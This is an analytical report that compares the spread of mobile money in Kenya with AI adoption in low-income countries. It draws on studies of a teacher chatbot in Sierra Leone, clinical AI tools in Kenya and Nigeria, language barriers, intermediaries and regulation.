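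The chatbot, theTeacher.AI, appeared in WhatsApp as another contact. During the study, it passed each message to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to give teaching advice in short, simple language and to assume that the classroom had few resources. It worked in English and answered only questions about education. Teachers received one to several hours of training. The analysis covers 40,350 queries from 469 teachers and head teachers over 17 months. It excludes the training day and 60 people who met the other criteria but sent no successful query after that day, so the figures slightly overstate usage.

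In an average month, 53 percent of the teachers used the chatbot on at least one day. Only 25 percent of surveyed teachers said they searched the web for help with teaching that often. In 69 percent of their conversations with the chatbot, teachers asked for facts or explanations, which a search engine also provides. The teachers had received training in using the chatbot but not in web search, which probably increased the difference in use.

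Use was regular but light. The median teacher sent about three queries a month, while the busiest tenth sent 21 or more. About 70 percent of teachers were active in their first month and roughly 25 percent in their seventeenth. The later figure is close to the share of mobile money accounts that customers use in a given month. The logs may undercount users, because they would count each shared phone as one user, and 40 percent of respondents said they had lent their phones to other teachers who wanted to use the chatbot.

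To compare the cost of web searches and AI answers, Björkegren and colleagues sent a random sample of the teachers' questions to Google through a connection in Freetown, using a browser set up to imitate a phone common in the region. Only 2 percent of the results came from Sierra Leonean sites. The average page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, about 3,100 times the 0.80 kilobytes used by the average AI answer. At the local price of $1.01 per gigabyte, a dollar's worth of data would load roughly 400 web pages or more than a million answers. The true ratio is smaller, because the answer figure counts only the text while the page figure counts everything the phone downloads. But even if an answer took ten times as much data as they estimated, it would use about 1/300 as much as a page.

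Including computing, a thousand AI answers cost $30.70 in early 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024, compared with $2.41 for loading a thousand search results. The claim that AI was 87 percent cheaper uses the 2024 figure. Almost all of that 30 cents was for computing, which the teachers got free. The data they used to load a thousand answers cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Twenty-five teachers from around the world each rated the quality of ten responses without knowing whether they came from the AI model or a web page. They scored the AI answers 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 higher for helpfulness on a five-point scale. They judged 10 percent of the AI answers and 31 percent of the search results to contain inaccurate information. Some AI answers were plainly wrong, including one stating that English has no two-letter words, followed by a list of some. The test put search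 at a disadvantage, because raters saw one result picked at random from the top five, while a person searching can compare several. The raters weren't in Sierra Leone, so they were better able to judge whether an answer was correct than whether it suited a class there.

The teachers leapfrogged the habit of searching the web, using a model that is now far out of date. But they still relied on phones, WhatsApp, a mobile network, their own schooling and English, which 95 percent of those surveyed named as a main language at home. Some teachers in the pilots struggled to write questions that the chatbot could answer usefully. Teachers with a bachelor's degree used it more than twice as much as the others, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

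### Language

A low-resource language has little digital text for a model to learn from. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), Misra, Zamir and colleagues classify countries by their dominant language and compare Microsoft's estimates of AI use. In 2025, the AI user share averaged 9.9 percent in low-resource-language countries and 21.3 percent elsewhere. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers attribute 2.1 points of this 11.4-point gap to language, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.8 points.

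The study describes this as a shortfall of about 20 percent, measured against the present share of 10 percent. Measured against the 12.1 percent expected without the language barrier, it is about 17 percent. The estimate may be too low, because language can also keep people off the internet, and adjusting for internet access removes that part of its effect. The data are also coarse. The study treats Benin as a high-resource country and Burkina Faso as a low-resource one, but Microsoft gives both the same West African average of 8.71 percent, so comparing them can't show any effect of language.

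The paper also says that low-resource-language countries are not catching up. It estimates that the gap changed by 0.08 points between 2024 and 2025, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 2.0, so this single year of data can't distinguish a gap that was closing quickly from one that was roughly doubling.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined the languages used in 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The sample included at most 250 people from any country. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally higher than the share of the population that knows English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. African languages were almost absent from the sample.

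They then compared how often people used each language with how well 15 models scored in it on a standard test. People used all the languages with scores below about 65 less than a hundredth as often as English, even widely spoken ones such as Arabic. Above 65, use rose with the score. The European and American languages in the test averaged 64.6, the Asian and Pacific ones 58.1 and the African ones 41.3.

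People may write in English because the chatbot is poor in their own language, in which case better models would mostly change the language they use. Another possible explanation is that people who know no English tried the chatbot and gave up, or never started, in which case better models would bring in new users. Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so we can't tell from their data how many people gave up. If the second explanation is largely right, AI use in a country could rise suddenly when models become good enough in its main language. Chatbots lack the network effects that made M-Pesa's adoption so rapid, and better performance in local languages is one of the few other things that could cause a similar rise.

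The models in that study are more than two years old, and Daepp and Slaughter say that performance across languages has improved since. But the gap was very large to begin with. In one comparison that the World Bank cites, accuracy across models was about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. Dialects can also reduce accuracy, even in major languages. Replacing one key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent cut one leading model's accuracy from 94 to about 65 percent.

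Voice services require the least from users but are the most demanding for the model, which must understand speech. For most African languages, fewer than 10 hours of clearly licensed, usable recordings exist. This shortage may be much cheaper to fix than a shortage of electricity. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and a local research network signed 15 agreements with broadcasters and government agencies, and increased the available recordings in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. At the preliminary cost of under $10 an hour, 10,000 hours would cost less than $100,000.

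### Missing complements and small AI

In a June 2026 essay, Mousa doubts that such repairs will be enough. She argues that poor countries lack many of AI's complements, the things it needs to be useful, all at once: reliable power, devices, connections, local data, and organisations able to act on what a model produces. Her examples go beyond infrastructure. In a South African screening study, a tuberculosis model that had passed validation elsewhere flagged only about 25 percent of abnormal X-rays. The developers of a skin-disease app reported roughly 70 percent accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients, but in Uganda its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17 percent of the time. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, 5 percent kept digital patient records.

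Mousa argues that when people lack several of the things they need to use AI, supplying one of them achieves little, so nobody has much reason to go first. This is her answer to the common objection that if AI became valuable enough, investors would pay for the missing power lines and phone masts. She adds that electricity has been useful for 140 years and 600 million Africans still don't have it.

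An example illustrates her point about several obstacles. Suppose using AI requires five complements, and 70 percent of people have each one, independently of the others. Then only 17 percent have all five. Supplying one complement to everybody raises that share to 24 percent, a gain of 7 percentage points. If everybody already had the other four, the same investment would raise the share from 70 to 100 percent, a gain of 30 points.

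The spread of mobile phones through the same countries over the last few decades makes the example of electricity less decisive. A family can buy a phone on its own and benefit at once, whereas a power grid takes large investments that pay off slowly and depend on governments. Demand for AI should therefore lead fairly readily to spending on phones, data plans and solar chargers, but do little to bring investment in grids and schools. Schools may be the harder problem, since 89 percent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't read and understand a simple text. Language data fall somewhere in between, because paying for them once would serve every speaker of a language, but no single speaker has a reason to pay.

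*Small AI, Big Impact* (World Bank, 2026) argues that many useful services can work without the missing complements. It describes small AI as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve particular local problems. Some use a small model on the phone, and others use a large model in a distant data centre that people reach by text or voice call. Capable models are also getting smaller and less expensive. The smallest model that was about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024, which is small enough for some phones. Over the same period, the price of a given amount of output at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents.

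Some of these tools already work well at narrow tasks. Nuru was more accurate than farm advisers at recognising diseased leaves, and Cough Against TB, which screens people in India by the sound of their cough, flagged nine in ten of those who had tuberculosis. More than 3 million people have enrolled in PROMPTS, although enrolling is closer to registering an account than to using one regularly. The World Bank accepts that small models do worse on complex or open-ended questions, and it gives examples of tools that failed in a new setting. One that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photos nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

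Small AI answers Mousa well on power, connections and devices, but less well on local data and on users' ability to act on advice. It also doesn't solve the problem of funding. The World Bank concedes that a tool for poor people may never repay its cost, however cheap it is to run, because its users can't pay what it is worth to them. Safaricom had a reason to extend M-Pesa to the next village because the people there would pay fees, whereas a free farming hotline gets more expensive with each village it adds and collects no fees to cover the cost. Before forecasting that such a service will spread, it is worth finding out who has agreed to pay for it after the pilot ends.

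## Allowing for agents and other human intermediaries

Fees gave Safaricom a reason to bring M-Pesa to a new village, but the company also needed a shopkeeper there who would put up her own money to become an agent. Villagers with phones and a good signal could still get little from M-Pesa if nobody nearby would exchange their cash. Anyone using mobile money to forecast AI adoption therefore has to ask whether AI needs similar intermediaries, and what would make them take part.

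### One day at an agent's shop

Agents usually have another business, such as a grocery, a petrol station or a shop selling phones and calling credit. According to the 2023 review by Jack, Suri and co-authors, a new agent in Kenya must buy about $1,000 of electronic value for each outlet, and roughly another $1,000 of replacement SIM cards. Safaricom pays the agent a commission on every deposit and withdrawal. The commission rises with the size of the transaction, but less than proportionally.

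An agent near a building site where workers send money home tends to run out of electronic value, while an agent in a village that receives the money tends to run out of cash. Restoring an agent's balance of cash and electronic value is called rebalancing.

The following accounts are for an imaginary agent in Nairobi who earns 10 cents on a deposit and 15 cents on a withdrawal.

| | Electronic value | Cash | Commission |
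|---|---|---|---|
| Start of day | $600 | $400 | |
| 30 deposits of $25 | −$750 | +$750 | $3.00 |
| 15 withdrawals of $20 | +$300 | −$300 | $2.25 |
| End of day | $150 | $850 | $5.25 |

Her float is still $1,000, but she has enough electronic value for only six deposits the next morning. To rebalance, she takes $450 in cash to a bank branch and buys electronic value with it. The order customers arrive in also matters. If all 30 depositors had come before anyone made a withdrawal, she would have run out after the 24th and turned six people away.

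Suppose the daily trip to the bank costs her $1 and a helper costs $2 a day. If she could earn 2 percent a month by spending the $1,000 on other stock, tying it up costs her another 80 cents per working day, assuming 25 a month. Her daily costs come to $3.80, which leaves a profit of $1.45. At an average commission of 11.7 cents, she needs 33 transactions a day to break even, or 16 if she serves the customers herself. This is a good reason to recruit people who already work behind a counter. Doubling her float would let her go to the bank every second day, but it would save only 50 cents a day in trips and cost another 80 cents, so she is better off sometimes running low.

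Safaricom tried to reduce these shortages by organising agents into groups. Jack and Suri explain that Safaricom originally required each group to operate in at least three places, which made the whole group less likely to run short of the same thing at once. One member acted as a head office, trading with Safaricom and supplying the others.

In 2008, 20 percent of M-Pesa users reported a delay in withdrawing money. In 70 percent of those delays the agent had no cash, so this problem affected about 14 percent of users. A year later that share was about 5 percent, and failures of Safaricom's network had become the main cause of delay. People got their money within a day in about four out of five cases.

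### From 4,000 agents to 11 million

At first, M-Pesa's customer base grew faster than its agent network. The number of users per agent rose from 200 to 1,000 during the first year or so, then fell to about 600 by mid-2009 as more shops joined. M-Pesa had just over 4,000 agents at the time of the first household survey in September 2008, about 16,000 a year later, and about 23,000 in January 2011, nearly four years after launch.

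Mobile money companies worldwide had 30 million registered agents in 2025, according to Storchi, but only 11 million were active in a given month. The number of registered agents therefore overstates the size of the working network, just as the number of registered accounts overstates regular use. Agents took in $430 billion in cash that year, or about $39,000 per active agent. That is $107 a day, or four deposits of the size used in the example. With a similar number of withdrawals, the average agent would earn about $1 a day on the commissions assumed above, so for many, mobile money must be a small sideline.

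Storchi also reports that the number of active accounts per active agent fell from 28 in 2021 to 19 in 2025, and suggests that agents can now spend more time with each customer. The figure of 19 doesn't fit the totals, since dividing 593 million monthly active accounts by 11 million active agents gives 54. Dividing by the 30 million registered agents gives about 20. The ratio probably did fall, because the number of active agents nearly doubled from 5.6 million in 2021 while the cash they took in rose by only 72 percent. But the average agent therefore has less business than before, and an agent with too little business eventually stops keeping a float.

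### Why agent density is weak evidence of cause

Countries where mobile money succeeded had far more agents per adult than countries where it failed. In the 22 countries that Evans and Pirchio studied, the median was 27.6 agents per 10,000 adults where mobile money grew rapidly, 9.5 where it grew slowly and 2.7 where it failed. The correlation between agent density and active use was 0.79.

A company may be able to make a service succeed by recruiting agents, but customers also attract agents, because agents live on commissions. Suppose an agent needs 16 transactions a day, as in the example, and each customer makes two a month. Over 25 working days, she needs 200 customers. A country where 55 percent of adults are customers could then support 27.5 agents per 10,000 adults, one with 20 percent could support 10, and one with 5 percent could support 2.5. These figures almost exactly match the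 three medians, without assuming that agents have any effect on adoption. The shares were chosen to fit, but they are believable.

Kenya's early record is consistent with this, since customer numbers grew faster than agent numbers for the first year. Other factors may also raise both numbers. A rule that lets ordinary shops act as agents may come with other rules that help phone companies, and strong demand for sending money home brings in both customers and shopkeepers. The choice of countries probably also inflated the correlation, because a sample with many clear successes and failures and few middling cases usually shows a stronger correlation than a representative one.

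Evans and Pirchio concluded, more cautiously, that the two sides must grow "hand in hand". Agents are necessary because customers deposit cash through them. But in Kenya's second survey round, only 1 percent of people who didn't use M-Pesa said it was because there were no agents where they lived, while 60 percent said they had no mobile phone. The survey left out the remote north and east, where agents were scarce, but in the areas it covered, a shortage of agents rarely kept people from using M-Pesa. A better test of whether agents cause adoption would place them in randomly chosen villages, or compare similar households at different distances from an agent, as Jack and Suri did to measure M-Pesa's benefits.

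Agent density is most useful to a forecaster as a sign of how a service is doing, because active agents who keep renewing their float evidently expect customers.

### Agents who overcharge

An agent who is paid by the transaction doesn't always have the same interests as her customer. Safaricom forbids agents to ask for extra cash on top of its fees, but Jack and Suri mention evidence that some did so anyway. They also cite reports of agents encouraging customers to split their transactions. If a $100 deposit earns an agent 20 cents and a $50 deposit earns her 15, two deposits of $50 earn her 10 cents more than one of $100. Deposits are free, so the customer loses only time, but splitting a withdrawal could also raise the fee. Jack and Suri give no rate for either practice, so their evidence shows only that some agents probably behaved this way.

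The share of users who said they trusted the agent they were asked about rose from 65 percent in 2008 to 95 percent in 2009. Part of the rise probably comes from a change in the question, which was about the closest agent in 2008 and about the agents in the customer's last two transactions in 2009, since people avoid agents they distrust. High trust is also compatible with a fair amount of overcharging, because a customer who doesn't know the official fee can't tell that she has paid too much.

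The same conflict could arise with AI. A shopkeeper who sells insecticide and consults a chatbot for farmers has a reason to pass on the advice to spray and leave out the advice to wait. Farmers who can't read the answer themselves would have no easy way to find out.

### Which of the agent's jobs AI still needs

A mobile money agent's main job, exchanging cash for electronic money and back, has no counterpart in AI. A chatbot handles no cash, so its owner can offer it in a new district without finding anyone there to hold a float. This is an advantage over M-Pesa, and a forecast that allows several years for building an agent network would be too slow for an ordinary chatbot.

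Agents also registered people, checked their identity and gave them someone to go back to when a withdrawal failed. New AI users may need similar help, especially those who read poorly or have no suitable phone. ICTworks, a blog for people who work on technology in development, cites M-Pesa as proof that poor infrastructure needn't stop progress. It predicts that city dwellers will use AI through WhatsApp and that people on the edges of cities will use it on simpler phones. But it predicts that people in remote villages will benefit mainly through traveling health workers who use AI.

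PROMPTS, the text-message service for Kenyan mothers, combines the two approaches. Software answers most questions, and health professionals take over in urgent cases. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes a study that gave access to pregnant women at randomly chosen clinics. They reported modest improvements in knowledge, preparation for birth and some aspects of newborn care. The mothers use the service directly, but its safety depends on having enough staff for the urgent cases.

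### AI used by health workers

The best evidence on AI delivered through an intermediary comes from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. While the officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

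*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was needed.

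The study also gives evidence on how hard it is to get intermediaries to use a tool. Officers had to click a button to run Penda's earlier version, and they did so in about 60 percent of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in the first month officers who could see its red alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than officers whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool in each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. After that, the share of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

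A mostly different team ran a separate trial at Penda between April and July 2025, this time measuring patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favored the AI group but was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in these clinics, which already had unusually good quality control, but a small one remains possible.

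Agweyu and colleagues did find better notes and more appropriate treatment plans in the AI group. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for the study considered 92 percent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. In 72 percent of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. The model cost 4 cents per patient, so the price of computing was hardly an obstacle compared with the officers' response to good advice.

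A study in Nigeria points to a different problem. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 660 patient visits with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano. Each worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. For these ratings, the researchers used only the 491 visits that took place after they corrected an error in how the plans were labelled.

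The health workers liked the model's comments and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative but added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The model's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The workers followed roughly a third of all suggestions and were barely better than chance at picking the ones the doctor would have agreed with.

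In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. This is reasonable for the tools they tested, but all three studies used models from early 2025 or before, which are far behind today's. Better models should help most with the problem in Nigeria, where much of the advice wasn't useful. They would help less with the problem in Kenya, where officers often failed to act on advice that was already good, so forecasters can't assume that more capable models will automatically improve care.

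The two countries' results are also a reason for caution about studies that judge AI from written answers or notes. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that language models in Rwanda outscored clinicians on every measure, with only slightly worse results in Kinyarwanda, and cost less than 1/500 as much per answer. That is encouraging about the models, but it doesn't show what a health worker will do with their answers. Miller, who tracks AI programmes for community health workers, describes another Rwandan trial in which no model beat the workers' own decisions about referring patients, which were already right 97.9 percent of the time and left little room for improvement. In Guatemala, by contrast, Miller reports that a tool that reads blood-pressure monitors and ultrasound signals helped detect more cases of dangerous high blood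 pressure in pregnancy.

There are few other good studies to draw on. In its 2026 report on AI, the World Bank finds that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Anja Sautmann, one of the researchers on the Nigerian study, co-wrote a review of AI tools for frontline health workers as background for that report.

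AI could still help if it let each worker see more patients. The research group Rethink Priorities estimates that much of the value of diagnostic and decision tools comes from treating more patients, not from greater accuracy. But at Penda, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without AI, so the tool in that form didn't relieve the severe shortage of staff. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

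### Teachers and farm advisers

Teachers have needed less persuasion. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) reports that teaching professionals account for 24 percent of Claude use in middle-income countries, second only to computing workers at 48 percent, and that more than half of teachers in many of these countries say they use AI. These figures exclude low-income countries, where there was too little use to analyse. Part of the difference may be that a teacher benefits at once when a chatbot drafts her lesson, whereas a clinical officer who gets a red alert has to stop and reconsider a decision he has just made.

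One teacher with a phone can also pass on what she learns to a class of children without phones. The evidence from Sierra Leone covers how often teachers used a chatbot and how good its answers were, but it doesn't cover whether their pupils learned more. The evidence on farm advisers has a similar gap. An adviser could take Nuru, the tool that diagnoses crop disease, from farm to farm, but farmers benefit only if he visits them and they act on the diagnosis.

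### When to limit a forecast by the number of intermediaries

The number of intermediaries should limit a forecast only where people can't do without them. A forecaster can test this by asking what would happen to a user if the health worker or teacher were absent. The table gives illustrative figures for a country with 10 million adults.

| What the person must do | What the number of people limits | Example |
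|---|---|---|
| Operate the AI for each user | The ceiling | 5,000 health workers, of whom 60% use the tool and each sees 500 adults a year, reach 1.5 million adults, or 15% |
| Teach each new user once | The speed of adoption | 5,000 health workers who each teach 20 adults a month add 1.2 million users a year, or 12% of adults |
| Take over difficult cases | The number of questions | 50 staff who each handle 40 cases a day can support 40,000 questions a day if 5% need a person |
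| Nothing | Nothing | An ordinary chatbot on the user's own phone |

The share of workers who use the tool matters as much as the number of workers. If only 25 percent of health workers kept using it, as with the teachers in Sierra Leone by their seventeenth month, the ceiling in the first row would fall from 15 percent to about 6 percent. A forecaster who assumes 60 percent should be able to say who will provide the kind of coaching that Penda did.

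How the intermediaries are paid also matters. M-Pesa's agents multiplied because each new customer brought commissions, so a forecast made in 2008 that assumed their number would stay at 4,000 would have been badly wrong. Health workers and teachers mostly depend on public budgets, so demand for a chatbot does little to increase their number. It is sensible to assume that the number of intermediaries will grow with use if they are paid for each use, and otherwise to assume only the growth that somebody has agreed to fund.

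Finally, the forecast has to specify whose use counts. In the first row of the table, 1.5 million adults receive care that draws on AI, but only 3,000 health workers operate it. If surveyors asked adults whether they had used AI, they would probably count few people besides these workers, who make up 0.03 percent of the population.

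## Allowing for regulation

Kenya's rules at the time barred banks from taking cash through shopkeepers, but Safaricom could do so with M-Pesa because the central bank had decided that the service was not banking. Otherwise, Safaricom would have needed a banking licence or a bank to run M-Pesa, and Kenya's adoption curve would probably look quite different. A forecaster who applies that curve to AI should know how Safaricom got permission and whether AI needs anything similar.

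### The letter of February 2007

The fullest early account is *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study that the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of financial policymakers, produced with the Central Bank of Kenya. Safaricom approached the central bank in August 2006. Staff from the bank's supervision, payments, legal and research departments questioned the company, and in December Safaricom submitted a detailed plan for limiting the risks.

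In January 2007, the central bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not banking business, which the Banking Act defined as taking deposits, running current accounts and lending or investing the money. They reasoned that agents paid in advance for their electronic value, customers earned no interest, and the cash would sit in a trust account that Safaricom couldn't use. Another lawyer might have disagreed, because a balance that customers can turn into cash whenever they like is very like a deposit repayable on demand. Even the governor of the time, Ndung’u, described M-Pesa inconsistently. His *A Digital Financial Services Revolution in Kenya* (2021) calls it a bank product in one line of a list and says in another that it was not a banking service.

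The central bank also lacked clear authority over payment companies that weren't banks. It had a general duty, dating from 2003, to promote safe and efficient payment systems, and it had drafted a payments law that parliament was slow to pass. It would have been content to let M-Pesa start and bring it under that law later. Safaricom wanted more certainty because Vodafone had invested so much, and it pressed for a written answer. In February 2007 the acting governor agreed to issue a short letter of no objection, and M-Pesa launched the next month.

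Ndung'u recalls that he "boldly blessed the project" after a demonstration. But he became governor only in March, so he was probably confirming a decision his predecessor had already put in writing.

### Supervision without a specific licence

The letter required Safaricom to protect customers against fraud, loss of money and loss of privacy, guard against money laundering, keep records for the authorities, obey existing law and send the central bank monthly returns, the first of which arrived in June 2007. The trust account and the limits on transfers came from the wider review rather than from the letter's conditions. A customer could send at most 35,000 shillings, about $450, in one transaction. The average transaction in the first 18 months was about 2,900 shillings, so the limit reduced the scope for laundering money without affecting most customers. Some customers and members of parliament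 still complained about the limit, and the central bank later doubled it.

Economists and lawyers use the term "regulatory forbearance" for this approach, in which a regulator lets a new service operate under supervision before specific rules for it exist. Safaricom held a telecommunications licence, and the communications regulator treated M-Pesa as an added service under it. The company also asked for the Central Bank of Kenya's approval before each extension, such as salary payments and school fees in 2008. Approval could be slow. The bank began reviewing a proposal for transfers from abroad in 2007, and the service did not launch until October 2009.

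Some of the oversight was weaker than it sounds, because Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that tested M-Pesa's systems, had also developed the software. But regulators did oversee M-Pesa, contrary to the popular story that it grew because nobody was regulating it. Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide, describes letters of no objection as an established tool of Kenyan regulators, with M-Pesa as the well-known example.

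### The banks object

By late 2008, M-Pesa had more customers than Kenya's banks combined. The banks complained of a double standard, because they carried the cost of banking regulation and could not use agents. They also had to supply cash to remote branches where M-Pesa's agents came to withdraw it. Ndung'u writes that his deputy had warned of massive bank failures if M-Pesa entered the market.

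Safaricom's main competitor, Zain, had a different complaint. It wanted to launch a new service, and a bank had applied on its behalf in October 2008. In a statement of 26 January 2009, the Central Bank of Kenya (2009) said that the applicant bank was still dealing with the issues raised, and that the central bank had no direct relationship with Zain. Yet Safaricom, also a phone company, had received a letter in its own name two years earlier. Forbearance depends on an official's judgement, so the first company to get it can gain a long lead over the next.

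In December 2008, the acting finance minister, John Michuki, publicly ordered an audit of M-Pesa. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. The following month, the Ministry of Finance (2009) announced that the central bank had audited the service and found it safe and reliable. But Ndung'u says that the central bank and Safaricom produced the audit document together overnight, and that it "was not an audit but a report to vindicate the success" of M-Pesa.

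The review is therefore poor evidence that M-Pesa was safe, but the central bank also had nearly two years of monthly returns and a survey of about 3,000 users, in which more than 80 percent were happy with the service. The ministry reported that about 17 billion shillings had moved through M-Pesa in August 2008, while deposits exceeded withdrawals by only 203 shillings per customer, or less than $3, so people were leaving little money in it. The amounts moving through M-Pesa were also still tiny compared with transfers between banks. A failure would have hurt many people but was unlikely to bring down a bank, which made it easier for the regulator to wait and watch.

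The announcement led more banks to work with M-Pesa. Standard Chartered became the second bank to hold its trust money, and others linked their accounts to the service. John Staley, a director of Equity Bank, still insisted in Electronic Payments International's *M-payments service provider* that "banks must control the financial transactions", although Equity had already launched a joint savings account with M-Pesa. Kenya also moved to let banks use agents, so it dealt with the double standard mainly by loosening the rules for banks.

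### The law arrives seven years later

The payments law took much longer. The president assented to the *National Payment System Act* on 2 December 2011, and it took effect on 24 March 2014 (Kenya Law, 2011). By that month, Kenya had 12.5 million active mobile money customers, according to *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014). In the meantime, Ndung'u says, the central bank supervised the market with draft guidelines not backed by an act of parliament.

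Detailed rules followed in August 2014. The Kenya Gazette's *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (2014) requires payment companies to obtain authorisation, hold a minimum amount of capital and keep at least as much in trust as they owe customers. They must report to the central bank within ten days of the end of each month, including on fraud, breakdowns and complaints. Much of this turned existing practice into law. Other provisions constrained companies more, making them liable for what their agents did under the agency agreement, barring them from demanding that an agent work only for them, and requiring them to admit inspectors.

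M-Pesa spread in Kenya before a law covered mobile money, so forecasters who expected adoption only after legislation would have missed it. But this also required a regulator with enough lawyers and payments specialists to assess the service and enough confidence to defend it. In a country without such a regulator, officials may be unwilling to approve a new service that no law covers.

### Bank-led rules in Nigeria and India

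In January 2010, Nyaoma, the Kenyan central bank director responsible for M-Pesa, explained Kenya's approach to a workshop in Lagos (*Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework Perspectives in Kenya*, 2010). Nigeria nevertheless let only banks and independent payment companies run mobile money services, and phone companies could take part only as partners in services that banks led. This kept the companies with the most customers, the best-known brands and the shops that already sold calling credit from running their own services. In 2015, Evans and Pirchio reported that the leading Nigerian service, from the independent company Pagatech, had 56 percent of a very small market.

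India's rules were closer to the bank-led model, in which only banks can run a mobile money service. Its guidelines let banks offer mobile payments only to their own customers, so the service could not easily reach people without a bank account. Phone companies ran electronic wallets under separate permission, outside the mobile banking system.

Both countries later loosened their rules. In 2018, Nigeria's central bank created the payment service bank, a type of bank with a limited licence that a phone company's subsidiary could hold. MTN and Airtel opened such banks in 2022, eleven years after the country's first mobile money launch. By then, OPay and other companies had built large agent networks, so the phone companies' late entry can't show what would have happened if Nigeria had admitted them in 2011.

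India opened applications for a similar licence, the payments bank, in 2014, and Airtel started one in 2017. Vodafone also received approval but closed M-Pesa in India, and Indians adopted UPI instead. Banks hold the money in UPI, while companies such as PhonePe and Google run many of the apps. Requiring banks to hold customers' accounts would have crippled M-Pesa in Kenya, but it did not stop phone payments in India once most adults had a bank account and other companies could design the service.

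Ghana and Sri Lanka give more support to the case for lighter rules. In 2008 Ghana put banks in charge of mobile money and required each service to be open to many banks and phone companies. In 2015 it let phone companies issue electronic money through subsidiaries, and by 2020 use was almost as high as in Kenya. In Sri Lanka, where the banks' services had made little progress, the central bank let other companies offer mobile money in 2011. The largest phone company, Dialog, signed up a million customers in its first year, but only 20 percent of them were active when Evans and Pirchio wrote.

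### Testing the link between light rules and rapid growth

Evans and Pirchio call heavy regulation "generally fatal" to mobile money and consider this their most robust finding. The table shows the 16 countries where mobile money clearly succeeded or failed, grouped by how heavily Evans and Pirchio judged it to be regulated. The "heavy" group includes countries they rated moderately heavy.

| | Light rules | Heavy rules |
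|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Rwanda, Somaliland, Tanzania, Uganda, Zimbabwe | Bangladesh |
| Failed | Burkina Faso | Haiti, India, Indonesia, Madagascar, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |

If rules were unrelated to the outcome, a split this lopsided in favour of light rules would occur by chance about once in 200 times. But Evans and Pirchio rated the rules already knowing which countries had succeeded, and some countries they rated differently had rules that are hard to tell apart. They rated restrictions minimal in Uganda, which required a phone company to have a partner bank, but moderately heavy in Madagascar, which required an exclusive partner bank. If these two countries swapped ratings, a split at least as lopsided would occur by chance about once in 15 times.

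"Heavy" also covers several different obstacles. Indonesia let phone companies issue electronic money but made it hard to check customers' identities through agents. In Haiti and Madagascar, phone companies led the main services despite the rules. Strict identity checks don't separate the two groups well either. Kenya required full registration for every account, while Nigeria, Haiti and South Africa, where mobile money failed, had simpler requirements for small accounts. The clearest difference is whether a phone company could run the service without a bank in charge, though Bangladesh is an exception. Its leading service, bKash, belonged to a bank but worked on all the main phone networks.

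A larger difficulty is that countries with weak banks may both need mobile money more and regulate it less. The median income per head was $1,007 in the countries where mobile money grew rapidly and $2,296 in those where it failed. Evans and Pirchio say that people in the poorest countries had the worst alternatives, and that their governments may have been desperate enough to try light rules. They concede that their data can't separate the effect of need from that of light regulation, but they still conclude that governments face a choice between light rules and a service that struggles.

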